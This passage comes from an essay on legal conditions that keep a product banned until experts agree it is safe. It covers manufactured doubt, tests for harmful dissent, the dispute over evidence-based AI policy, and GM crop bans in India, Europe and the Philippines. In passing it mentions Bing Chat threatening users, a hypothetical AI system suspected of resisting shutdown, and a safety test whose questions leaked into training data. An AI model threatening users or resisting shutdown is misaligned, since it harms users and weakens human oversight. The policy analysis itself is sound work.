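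Keeping insiders in the pool of experts would give the developer some control over who is in it, because the developer hires them and can dismiss them. If the rule counted only people with first-hand experience, the developer could add supporters by recruiting them. A government could compromise by hearing insiders as witnesses and leaving the verdict to others. But unless outsiders could also examine the models, the judges would rely on testimony they couldn't check, from people whose employer might decide who was available to testify.

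## Manufactured doubt and how to tell it from honest dissent

Judges who can't check the testimony they hear have good reason to doubt it, and anyone who benefits from their doubt can try to prolong it. Manufactured doubt is apparent expert disagreement that someone keeps up for its effect on policy, whatever the evidence shows. Because disagreement leaves the default in place, manufactured doubt helps the producer of a legal product. When a product is banned, it helps its opponents and any company that sells a substitute.

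The best-known example of manufactured doubt protected a legal product, cigarettes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) retells the story from *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1953, after a year of alarming news about smoking and cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter the bad publicity. They created a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The industry's own research had already linked smoking to disease, but the companies didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe as long as people thought scientists still disagreed.

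### Ways to keep a question open

Someone who wants a question to stay open can raise the standard of proof each time a study meets it. Suppose a machine runs 3,000 times without an accident. By a common statistical rule, this gives 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 1,000 runs. An opponent can reply that the rate must be below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 accident-free runs to show, and once those are done, ask for one in 100,000. Each of these demands is reasonable if an accident would be terrible enough, so a high standard isn't a sign of bad faith, but raising it whenever someone meets it is more suspicious.

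*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped organise its campaign of delay. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green was thinking of a product already on sale, where the demand delays regulation. When a regulator demands proof before a new drug can go on sale, the demand delays the drug instead.

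People sometimes demand evidence that cannot exist yet. Nobody can produce a 30-year study of a product that is five years old. Early researchers on the ozone hole and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, so a legislator who insisted on seeing it first would have had to wait for it to happen. Under a ban, an opponent of lifting it can ask for long experience with a product that nobody is allowed to use.

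Signatures can make a small group look like a large part of a field. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus on climate change, had 105 signatories. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed. Few readers know how many climate scientists there are, so they can't tell whether 105 is most of them or a tiny fraction. Opponents of GM crops have also gathered signatures against claims of consensus. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, but the public estimates around 57–67%. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites studies in which people's estimates of the consensus fell after they read material from sceptical organisations, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space.

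Scientists also supply material for manufactured doubt, because they normally state what they don't know. In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against action on climate change, described the science as some facts, lots of uncertainty and plain ignorance. Almost any young field fits that description, including fields whose researchers turn out to be right about a danger.

### How true results can mislead a policymaker

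Citing outliers, genuine studies whose results favour the wrong conclusion, is surprisingly effective. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 55%, but the scientists know only that B's rate is either 55% or 45%. They test whichever treatment they currently prefer, share results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Policymakers run no tests, start out sceptical of B, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policymakers only those that favour A.

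The propagandist fabricated no evidence and had no effect on the scientists. Yet in many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Suppose 20 scientists each try treatment B on ten patients. By chance, about 26% of such small studies will have more failures than successes, so the propagandist can expect about five results per round that suit his purpose. The weight of a study depends on its successes minus its failures. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of +1, while the misleading studies together score about −16. A policymaker therefore has to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move toward the truth in the long run. This assumes that policymakers count a study twice if they hear of it from both its author and the propagandist. If they could recognise the duplicates,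 nine scientists would be enough.

Larger studies help far more than additional scientists do. With 100 patients per study, an average study scores +10 and the misleading ones still total only about −16, so hearing from two scientists is enough to outweigh them. If the number of scientists doubled but each policymaker still heard from the same few, the change would only give the propagandist twice as many outliers.

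A propagandist with money can also produce outliers. Suppose they can afford to treat 1,000 patients with B. If they run one large study, the result will favour A less than once in 1,000 attempts. If they count each patient as a separate study and publish only the failures, they will publish about 450 true reports of B failing and none of B working.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side every round, a practice similar in spirit to what the US Fairness Doctrine required of broadcasters from 1949 to 1987. They found that such "fair" reporting can inadvertently have the same effect as propaganda. Earlier work on this type of model had found that scientists often do better when they share results slowly, because they are less likely to settle on a wrong answer early. But a longer debate also gives a winning propagandist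 more time to mislead policymakers.

The policymakers in the model are rather naive, since they never ask why someone keeps sending them bad news about B. Real officials would discount a tobacco company's mailings at least somewhat. For a consensus condition, it matters more that the scientists in the model still reach the right answer. A law that counted the scientists' own views would therefore get the right answer, but one that let a minister decide whether scientists agreed would depend on the person the propagandist had misled.

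### What persistent objections do to scientists

Scientists can't always ignore a campaign against their findings. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how objections can take up their time and make them timid. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows a sharp recent rise in Northern Hemisphere temperatures. Two critics from outside climate science attacked it in 2003 and 2005. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the first critique used an incorrect version of the data and the second discarded the pattern that recorded the warming. Congressman Joe Barton then demanded that Mann hand over his computer code, lists of his funders and a history of his research. Mann called responding "a major time sink". A review by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the graph, though with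 less confidence in temperatures before 1600, an uncertainty the original papers had acknowledged.

The evidence that the attacks make scientists timid is weaker. Several studies found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea-level rise. Fear of being called alarmist may be one reason, and one scientist admitted that cautious estimates made her feel more "secure". But scientists' ordinary reluctance to raise false alarms would have the same effect, and Biddle and Leuschner accept that the attacks' influence needs more study.

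In 2019, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues modelled how a minority who resist the evidence can affect a whole field. Their simulated scientists updated their beliefs using the historical climate record and what they heard from one another. When the minority joined the discussion, the community still reached firm agreement that the climate was changing, but later, and the simulated public remained unsure. Under a strict consensus condition, such a minority could block agreement without influencing anyone. At a 90% threshold, it would need to make up just over 10% of the pool, or just over 5% if one in 20 of the other experts also dissented by mistake.

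### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The tobacco companies' opponents had decades of data on smokers. People who want to regulate AI have much less, and some of their critics think legislators should wait for more. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants regulators to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton object to estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because nobody has past data to calibrate them. The worry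 behind these objections is sensible, because a law aimed at the wrong danger can cost a great deal, protect nobody and be hard to repeal.

Casper and colleagues answer that waiting may not produce the evidence. Developers hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A good record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

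Their solution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and they accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Here a lack of evidence is a reason to act, because the rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that these would add little burden, since leading developers had already promised some of the most demanding ones. They answer the objection that disclosures might lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

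That is a good answer to anyone who opposes even reporting rules for lack of evidence, but it's unclear how many of the people they criticise hold that view. Bommasani's group called for incident reporting, a registry and monitoring, though it didn't give regulators a particular role in them. The argument also gives little support to a ban on superintelligence, which is among the most substantive kinds of regulation. It would support reporting rules whether or not a ban is the default, because experts need evidence to decide either to lift a ban or to impose one.

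Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. The nondisclosure was a failure, because a legislator might have read the article differently knowing about these ties. But it doesn't make the argument wrong, and it involved fewer than a third of the authors. Casper and colleagues also set quotations from the tobacco and climate debates beside a recent letter on AI to show how alike they sound. The resemblance is a weak sign of bad faith, because honest people who think the evidence is thin would use the same words.

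### Tests for harmful dissent

A sponsor's money is a warning sign, but it is a poor way to tell manufactured doubt from honest dissent. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted an IPCC report. Biddle and Leuschner object to the offer, but not simply because it rewarded a particular result or served a political agenda. Scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can draw some of them to approaches their colleagues neglect. Some climate sceptics are also sincere, and outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives.

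Biddle and Leuschner instead propose four conditions that together make dissent from a hypothesis harmful to science: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Dissent that doesn't meet all four may still be harmful.

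Their example of a broken standard concerns bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although toxicologists' guidelines call for animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested. A reader can tell that this choice of rat was wrong without knowing what the researchers intended.

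The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that such tests give wrong results. As Miller reports in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, threaten drug companies' profits, so the condition about producers doesn't cover them. Even climate scepticism fits the condition imperfectly, because it hurts makers of wind and solar power. They add that scientists often disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, since some discard as noise what others consider a signal. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* they call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to public policy.

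Useful critics have suffered from this kind of targeting. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher who has testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating how quickly second-hand smoke harms the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that he was accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from a policy discussion list. Suppressing dissent can also harm the public. According to Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, a committee of scientists suppressed internal dissent for the sake of consensus before the US vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu in 1976. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was later linked to a rare nerve disorder.

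The philosopher Boaz Miller agrees that the conditions about producers fail but wants to keep their purpose. He would disregard dissent that meets any of three conditions: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying; it would spread the risks of error unfairly; or it sets unworkable standards of evidence. Standards are unworkable if they don't let researchers tell a real effect from chance, or if the dissenter knows that they make some result practically unattainable. Unlike Biddle and Leuschner's test, this third condition covers a product's opponents as well as its producers. It would rule out dissent from an opponent who keeps demanding a lower accident rate so that no product can pass.

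Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks whether knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. He proposes three signs that it is: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards, several different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Knowledge was not the best explanation in 1956, when American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared losing authority to physicists. Something other than knowledge might also better explain an agreement that an AI system is safe, if everyone who shared it worked for developers and relied on the same company's tests.

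### A sincere dissenter who is wrong and a paid one who is right

Suppose the law bans an AI system until experts agree that it is safe. The system is safe, and most experts think so, but two object. Ruth, a university researcher with no outside funding, sincerely believes that the system resists being switched off, but she counts any delay as resistance, and every computer takes a moment to shut down. Karl works for a rival company that would lose sales if the ban ended. He correctly reports, and anyone can check, that the questions in the main safety test had leaked into the system's training data, so its score shows only that it memorised the answers.

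| Test | Ruth, sincere and wrong | Karl, paid and right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Clears her | Dismisses him |
| Biddle and Leuschner | Clears her | Clears him |
| Miller, standards of evidence | Dismisses her if she knows that no system could pass | Clears him |
| Miller, political process | Clears her | Dismisses him if his employer lobbies heavily |

The conflict-of-interest test gets both of them wrong. Ruth passes Biddle and Leuschner's test only because she wants to protect the public at a producer's expense. If she had used equally poor methods to deny a danger that other experts recognised, she could have failed it. They designed the test for cases where companies defend products on the market, and it can't detect manufactured doubt that keeps a ban in place. Miller's condition on evidence works best, but whoever applies it has to understand shutdown tests well enough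 to see what is wrong with Ruth's. A minister would probably have to ask the experts who already disagree with Ruth.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* offers a simpler test, which looks for skewed science and effective publicity. By that test, Ruth does little harm until someone who wants to keep the ban pays to spread her results. Karl's finding is sound, however widely his employer publicises it. It shows only that the experts should run a new test, not that the system is dangerous, and they would benefit from listening to him.

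All these tests become riskier once a law depends on them, because a majority could use them to remove its critics. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Miller, 2024) discusses the philosopher Peter Vickers's proposal to treat a claim as settled when at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. Vickers thinks scientists should be kept away from this criterion because they might coerce or silence colleagues to reach 95%. A consensus condition would write such a target into law, where every scientist in the field could see it.

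The hardest case for the tests is the honest scientist who won't call a superintelligence safe until someone has built and observed one. If the law forbids building one, she has knowingly set a standard that no evidence can meet, so she would be dismissed under Miller's condition. But she may be right about what the evidence can show. Removing her from the pool would then produce a consensus among people willing to accept weaker evidence.

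## GM crops: restrictions that outlasted safety assessments

Since February 2010, India has had a two-part condition on Bt brinjal much like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Bt brinjal is an aubergine with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to its main insect pest. It was developed by Mahyco, an Indian seed company 26% owned by Monsanto. In October 2009 the government's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee backed its release with one member dissenting, according to a timeline by PRS Legislative Research, an Indian non-profit that follows parliament. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings with almost 8,000 people across seven cities and declined to follow the committee.

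Outlook India's *'A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal...'* gives the text of Ramesh's decision. The moratorium would last until "independent scientific studies establish, to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals", that the crop is safe in the long term for people and the environment, including India's many native varieties of brinjal. Ramesh didn't specify which professionals had to be satisfied, or how to measure the public's satisfaction. Near the end he described the duration differently, saying the moratorium would continue "for as long as it is needed to establish public trust and confidence", which no safety study is certain to produce.

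Ramesh cited the lack of a clear scientific consensus, but also the opposition of state governments, negative public sentiment and the absence of any urgency. Every state that had written to him urged caution, and Kerala wanted a national moratorium of at least 50 years. He also wrongly thought Bt brinjal would be the first GM vegetable anywhere in the world. American shops had sold a GM tomato in the 1990s.

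Some of the scientific complaints were substantial. The developers had run the safety tests themselves. In 2006 an expert committee had asked for several further tests, but a second committee, which included some of the same members, dropped the request. M. S. Swaminathan, India's most senior agricultural scientist, wanted two steps completed before any decision: conserving the native varieties, and having two national institutes study the effects of eating Bt brinjal over a long period. If Ramesh had made those two steps the only conditions, anyone could have checked whether they had been met.

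Ramesh later repeated the condition in an answer to Parliament. He had also changed "Approval" in the committee's name to "Appraisal". India never created the independent regulator he hoped for, because the bill to establish it lapsed in 2014. In 2020 the committee allowed field trials of two other Bt brinjal varieties, from a public research institute, but only in states that consented. The moratorium on the original crop remains. A panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops in February 2026, focusing on field trials of GM mustard, and in December the government was still undecided, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026).

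Bangladesh approved the same inserted gene in local varieties in 2013, and 20 farmers received the first seedlings in January 2014. Tens of thousands now grow the crop. In a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers, the International Food Policy Research Institute found that Bt brinjal raised yields by about half and cut spending on pesticides by more than a third. The US aid agency funded the trial and had helped fund the crop's development. The trial is good evidence about farming, but it didn't follow the people who ate the aubergines, so it doesn't answer Swaminathan's question. More than a decade of consumption in Bangladesh has produced no known outbreak of illness, but, as with American food ingredients, that is weak evidence about harm that develops slowly.

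### Europe's undecided applications

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999, five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Legislators were able to meet this condition, and approvals resumed in May 2004, a month after the rules took effect.

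The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium without adopting one in law, and that this had caused "undue delay" in processing applications. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined. Bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment, it found, although there was enough evidence to carry one out. The panel found that uncertainty doesn't entitle a government to postpone a decision indefinitely, but it did not decide whether GM crops are safe.

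Applications to grow GM crops in Europe continued to stall after 2004. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell seed for an insect-resistant maize called 1507. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and repeated it several times. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to advance the application. When governments voted in 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed the maize and five supported it, but the opponents lacked the weighted majority needed to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize but did not, so the default determined the outcome, as it did with the divided panel of 20 described earlier.

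In 2015, a new directive let governments ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social impact, without disputing EFSA's assessment. Seventeen countries used it, along with four regions in two others. Such wide use suggests that scientific doubt was not the main obstacle. Many governments apparently had other objections all along and had cited safety because it was the ground the law allowed.

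The EU has been more willing to relax its rules for gene-edited plants. Breeders alter these plants' own DNA and don't necessarily add genes from another species. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would treat many of these plants like conventional ones, if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Only their seed would need a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the GM rules. The agreement then went to the Parliament and the member states for formal approval. It moves the new plants into a different legal category, so it doesn't require scientists to settle their dispute about older GM crops.

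### The Philippine ruling on Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, a government body, developed it with the International Rice Research Institute. Regulators allowed farmers to grow it commercially in 2021. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court to stop both Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant from a public university.

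The same groups had sued in 2012 over field trials of the eggplant. They won in the Supreme Court in 2015, and the justices also halted all new applications for GM organisms. In 2016 the court set aside that decision because the trials had already ended. The justices thought waiting for a live case before ruling on safety would benefit the public more.

That case reached the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), which heard experts from both sides question one another's evidence in joint sessions. The judges concluded that "no consensus could be reached on the safety or harmful effects" of the two crops. They acknowledged a comprehensive literature showing that GM foods are safe, but said independent studies and anecdotes prevented them from ruling out serious harm. One anecdote came from a community doctor who had seen more skin complaints near Bt maize fields but had not been able to do a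 complete study. The court applied the precautionary principle, which favours protecting the environment when serious and irreversible damage is plausible but uncertain, and placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the status quo.

The court's reasoning has a gap. The regulations it quoted allow agencies to act against a possible harm before scientists agree on it, but they also provide that a lack of consensus "shall not be interpreted as indicating a particular level of risk". The court nevertheless held that potentially grave threats arose "by reason of the conflicting scientific views", which comes close to treating the disagreement as the danger. Each side chose its own witnesses, so disagreement in the courtroom was almost guaranteed, whatever the balance of opinion among other scientists. A few credible dissenters were enough to establish it, as in the American drug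 cases.

The court's other ground was stronger. Regulators monitored whether insects were becoming resistant, but not the health of people who ate the crops. An assessor testified that the review had relied on scientific literature and that the assessors did no experiments. Farmers could resell seed to people with no clear duty to report it, and permits for commercial growing no longer expired. On health, the agencies answered that the GM rice had proved substantially equivalent to ordinary rice, so there was nothing particular to monitor. Even if the judges were right to reject that answer, the agencies could correct these faults by writing better rules, whereas they had no way to make opposing witnesses agree.

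A Philippine court barred commercial growing of Golden Rice until government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements", according to *Philippine court blocks GMO 'golden rice' production over safety fears* (2024). Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already given the rice favourable food safety evaluations. Delay may do harm, since vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year worldwide and half of them die within 12 months. Golden Rice could prevent only some of these cases, and only if families ate it regularly.

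In August 2024 the court lifted its broader ban on testing, using and importing all GM organisms, saying that other applicants had not had a hearing, as BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov’t motion* reports. The government had also warned that pig and poultry farmers depended on imported GM feed. The court kept its ban on the two crops. Fifty members of the national science academy signed a statement objecting to the delay (NAST PHL, 2024), and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Supreme Court was still reviewing it in December 2025, according to a US government study cited by Manila Bulletin (2025).

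Companies have since tried to influence how judges think about such cases. In September 2025, while the appeal was pending, the biotechnology group ISAAA and Bayer CropScience held a workshop at which judges, academics and regulators called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle. A second workshop followed in autumn 2026 with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) lists participants from the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals and describes a visit to a seed plant. Teaching judges some biology is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the workshops changed a vote. But it is awkward for a seed company to help organise them, because the courts decide whether farmers may grow GM crops.

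### What the assessments found

The most thorough assessment is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2016. A committee of 20 reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared long-term health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no pattern of disease that GM food would explain. The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it described resistant weeds and insects as a major agricultural problem. It found no sign that GM crops had made US yields grow faster.

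The strongest reply, *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015), predates the report and was signed by more than 300 researchers. Hilbeck and colleagues pointed out that nobody had conducted an epidemiological study of people who eat GM food. They objected that most projects in a large EU-funded research programme, which supporters often cited, were not designed to test whether particular GM foods were safe to eat. They also cited a 2011 review of feeding studies in which about as many research groups raised serious concerns as found GM products as safe as conventional ones, and in which companies had done most of the studies that found them as safe. Some organisations that supporters count as endorsing GM food had also attached conditions. The American Medical Association, for example, wanted mandatory safety assessments before sale, which the United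 States didn't require.

In a survey of 62 scientists, molecular biologists and those with industry funding tended to favour GM crops, while ecologists and those with public funding were more often sceptical. The sample was small, but it shows how much the choice of experts could matter. A panel of molecular biologists and a panel of ecologists might reach opposite verdicts even if every member were honest.

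The lack of epidemiological studies is a real weakness, and the transatlantic comparison only partly makes up for it. Europeans and Americans differ in diet, medical care and much else. If GM food had doubled the rate of a common disease, the comparison would probably have revealed it, but those differences could have hidden a rise of a few per cent. For most of the period American food carried no GM labels, so researchers would have struggled to sort people by how much GM food they ate.

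The signatures are weaker evidence, because they don't show how common dissent is. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The scientists' 88% would meet a consensus threshold of 75% but narrowly miss one of 90%. Under a condition like India's, the public's 37% would keep the ban in place whatever the scientists thought. The members surveyed came from every field, though, so most weren't experts on food safety.

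Part of the dispute is over whether GM crops can be judged safe as a group. Hilbeck and colleagues argue that scientists can only assess them one at a time, and the Academies' committee also warned against sweeping statements about them. The committee's main finding covered crops already on sale, so it doesn't establish that the next one will be safe. But someone who accepts the case-by-case approach can't use general doubts about genetic modification to refuse a crop that has passed its assessment.

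### Who paid for the evidence and who sat on the committee

*Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) examined 94 papers on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. Papers with an author employed by the industry were much more likely to favour the product. Industry funding on its own was not associated with favourable results, although sponsorship was in the drug trials that Cochrane reviewed.

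As with drugs, the favourable results from company authors could partly reflect companies abandoning weak products early rather than bias. A 2016 study by Guillemaud and colleagues found conflicts of interest in 40% of several hundred papers on how well Bt crops work and how long pests take to overcome them. Favourable results were 50% more common in those papers. That study measured performance rather than safety. Together, the two studies justify extra scrutiny of company papers, but they do not show that the crops are harmful.

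In *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, Krimsky and Schwab (2017) found that six of the 20 committee members had patents or industry research funding relevant to GM crops, and that the report disclosed none of this. They also objected that the Academies took donations from biotechnology companies. The Academies stood by the committee and said they had followed their own conflict-of-interest policy. Schwab had worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, but readers can check the patents and grants themselves.

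The Academies should have disclosed these ties, but it is less clear whether the ties changed the report. Six committed members could not have produced a unanimous report alone, because the other 14 had to accept it. Those 14 might still have deferred to colleagues who knew the technology best, or relied on a literature companies had helped to shape. The finding also agrees with assessments by EFSA and regulators on several continents, though many of these bodies read the same company data, as with glyphosate.

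### Did doubt keep the restrictions in place?

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed GM maize, and two months later Kenya's cabinet banned imports of GM food. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, mainly because the groups of rats were too small and the strain is prone to tumours anyway. Another journal republished it in 2014. Kenya lifted the ban in October 2022, during the worst drought in 40 years. The disputed study apparently prompted the ban, which stayed in place for about nine years after the retraction. Hunger seems to have influenced the decision to lift it more than any new safety finding did.

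Séralini had also assessed Bt brinjal for Greenpeace and advised Ramesh that it was too risky to commercialise. Other foreign scientists were more careful, including David Andow of the University of Minnesota, who questioned whether the environmental assessment was adequate but wouldn't conclude that it was wrong. Ramesh listed both men's views among his reasons for caution. This fits the idea that sustained doubt matters, but he had several other reasons to refuse.

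One concern was seed ownership. Ramesh wrote that Monsanto's image had influenced public concerns very heavily, and if GM varieties were introduced at all, he wanted publicly developed ones to come first. The concern persists. Chauhan (2026), in *Farmer groups warn MPs that Seeds Bill and trade deals could weaken*, reports fears that a draft law and trade talks would strengthen corporate control of seed. But corporate ownership can't explain every restriction. Scientists at Delhi University developed GM mustard with public money, and it is still held up years after the regulator first recommended it. In the Philippines, public institutions developed both of the banned crops, although Greenpeace welcomed the ruling partly as a defence of farmers' control over seed.

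Trade explains why the same doubts affect products so differently. Europe imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, most of it GM, to feed animals. The Commission regularly approves such imports on the strength of EFSA's opinions after governments fail to agree, as they also failed to agree on growing 1507 maize. The Philippines likewise kept its GM feed. Business Standard's *India will never allow imports of genetically modified products* (2026) reports that India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, ruled out GM imports permanently in November 2026, which leaves no room for safety evidence to change the policy. Yet India had allowed in 1.2 million tonnes of GM soya meal in 2021, when its poultry farmers were short of feed.

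Consumer choice fits this pattern too. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61% of Europeans disagreed that GM food should be encouraged. European shops must label GM food but not meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed, so farmers can use the feed without losing customers who object to GM food. Without labels, only a ban lets people who dislike the technology avoid it. Ramesh thought labelling impractical in Indian markets, and the Philippine judges complained that nobody would have to label Bt eggplant. The dispute has now reached gene editing. GMWatch, a group opposed to GM crops, reports in *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid to prevent unlawful GMO regulations being* that the government decided to continue without labels after a court ruled in 2026 that ministers had made England's rules for gene-edited plants unlawfully.

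Hostility among consumers isn't universal. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, reliable information and confidence that shops would stock Golden Rice were the strongest predictors of wanting to eat it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). Many Indian farmers already plant GM seed without approval. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) describes a study that found unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 24–30% of the country's cotton land. Weeding an acre by hand costs 12,000 to 15,000 rupees, while spraying it costs under 900. The seed industry supported the study and loses sales to illegal seed, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. If the estimate is even roughly right, the restriction hasn't stopped the planting or any harm it may cause, and has made both harder to study.

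Distrust after food scandals partly explains the timing of the restrictions in Europe. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe before admitting in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, and the first large shipments of GM soya arrived that autumn. A scandal over dioxin in Belgian chickens broke weeks before the five governments made their declaration in 1999. After such failures, another official assurance of safety did little to reassure people, however good the science behind it. But Britain, where the cattle disease did the most damage, was one of the five countries that voted for 1507 maize in 2014, and neither India nor the Philippines had a comparable scandal.

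Scientific doubt probably mattered most in the Philippines, where regulators had approved the crops and a court stopped them expressly because experts disagreed, though the judges also had a separate complaint about monitoring. Governments in Europe and India had enough other reasons to refuse GM crops that their restrictions might well have survived a scientific consensus. Those governments could cite doubt as a neutral-sounding justification, and opponents could use it to block a crop without first persuading the public that Monsanto, imports or unlabelled food were the real problem. When livestock farmers needed GM feed, the same governments usually accepted it despite the doubt.

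## Nuclear power: bans tied to proof of safe waste disposal

India's condition for Bt brinjal didn't specify what anyone would have to prove. In the 1970s, Sweden and California allowed new nuclear reactors only if there was a safe way to dispose of the waste, which sounds more definite. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and neither place had anywhere permanent to put it. The Swedish government declared its condition met after little more than two years, while California's is still unmet after 50 years.

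### Sweden's demand for "absolutely safe" storage

Thorbjörn Fälldin became Sweden's prime minister in 1976 after promising to close the country's reactors by 1985. But his Centre Party governed with two parties that supported nuclear power, and they compromised on the Stipulation Act of April 1977. Under the act, the owner of a new reactor could fuel it only after showing "how and where" absolutely safe final storage was possible. The owner could plan to bury the spent fuel directly, or to have it reprocessed and bury the remaining high-level waste. Reprocessing separates out the reusable uranium and plutonium.

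Under the law, opponents could hope to stop new reactors while supporters could expect to run them, according to a 2010 legal study published by SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company. Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews bills, had proposed the word "safe", but the minister insisted on "absolutely safe". In its explanatory notes, the government said the waste must be kept apart from all life. When the communist party objected that nobody could meet such a demand, a parliamentary committee kept the wording but added that it did not intend the law to be applied in a "draconian" way. Both sides could therefore cite parliament to support their reading.

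*Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts*, by the chemist Rydberg (1981), reports that the power companies had two idle reactors and that each week of delay cost them $1–2 million. The companies set up the KBS project, which hired about 450 experts and produced its first report, KBS-1, in November 1977. The project's first two reports cost about $15 million, about as much as two or three months of delay.

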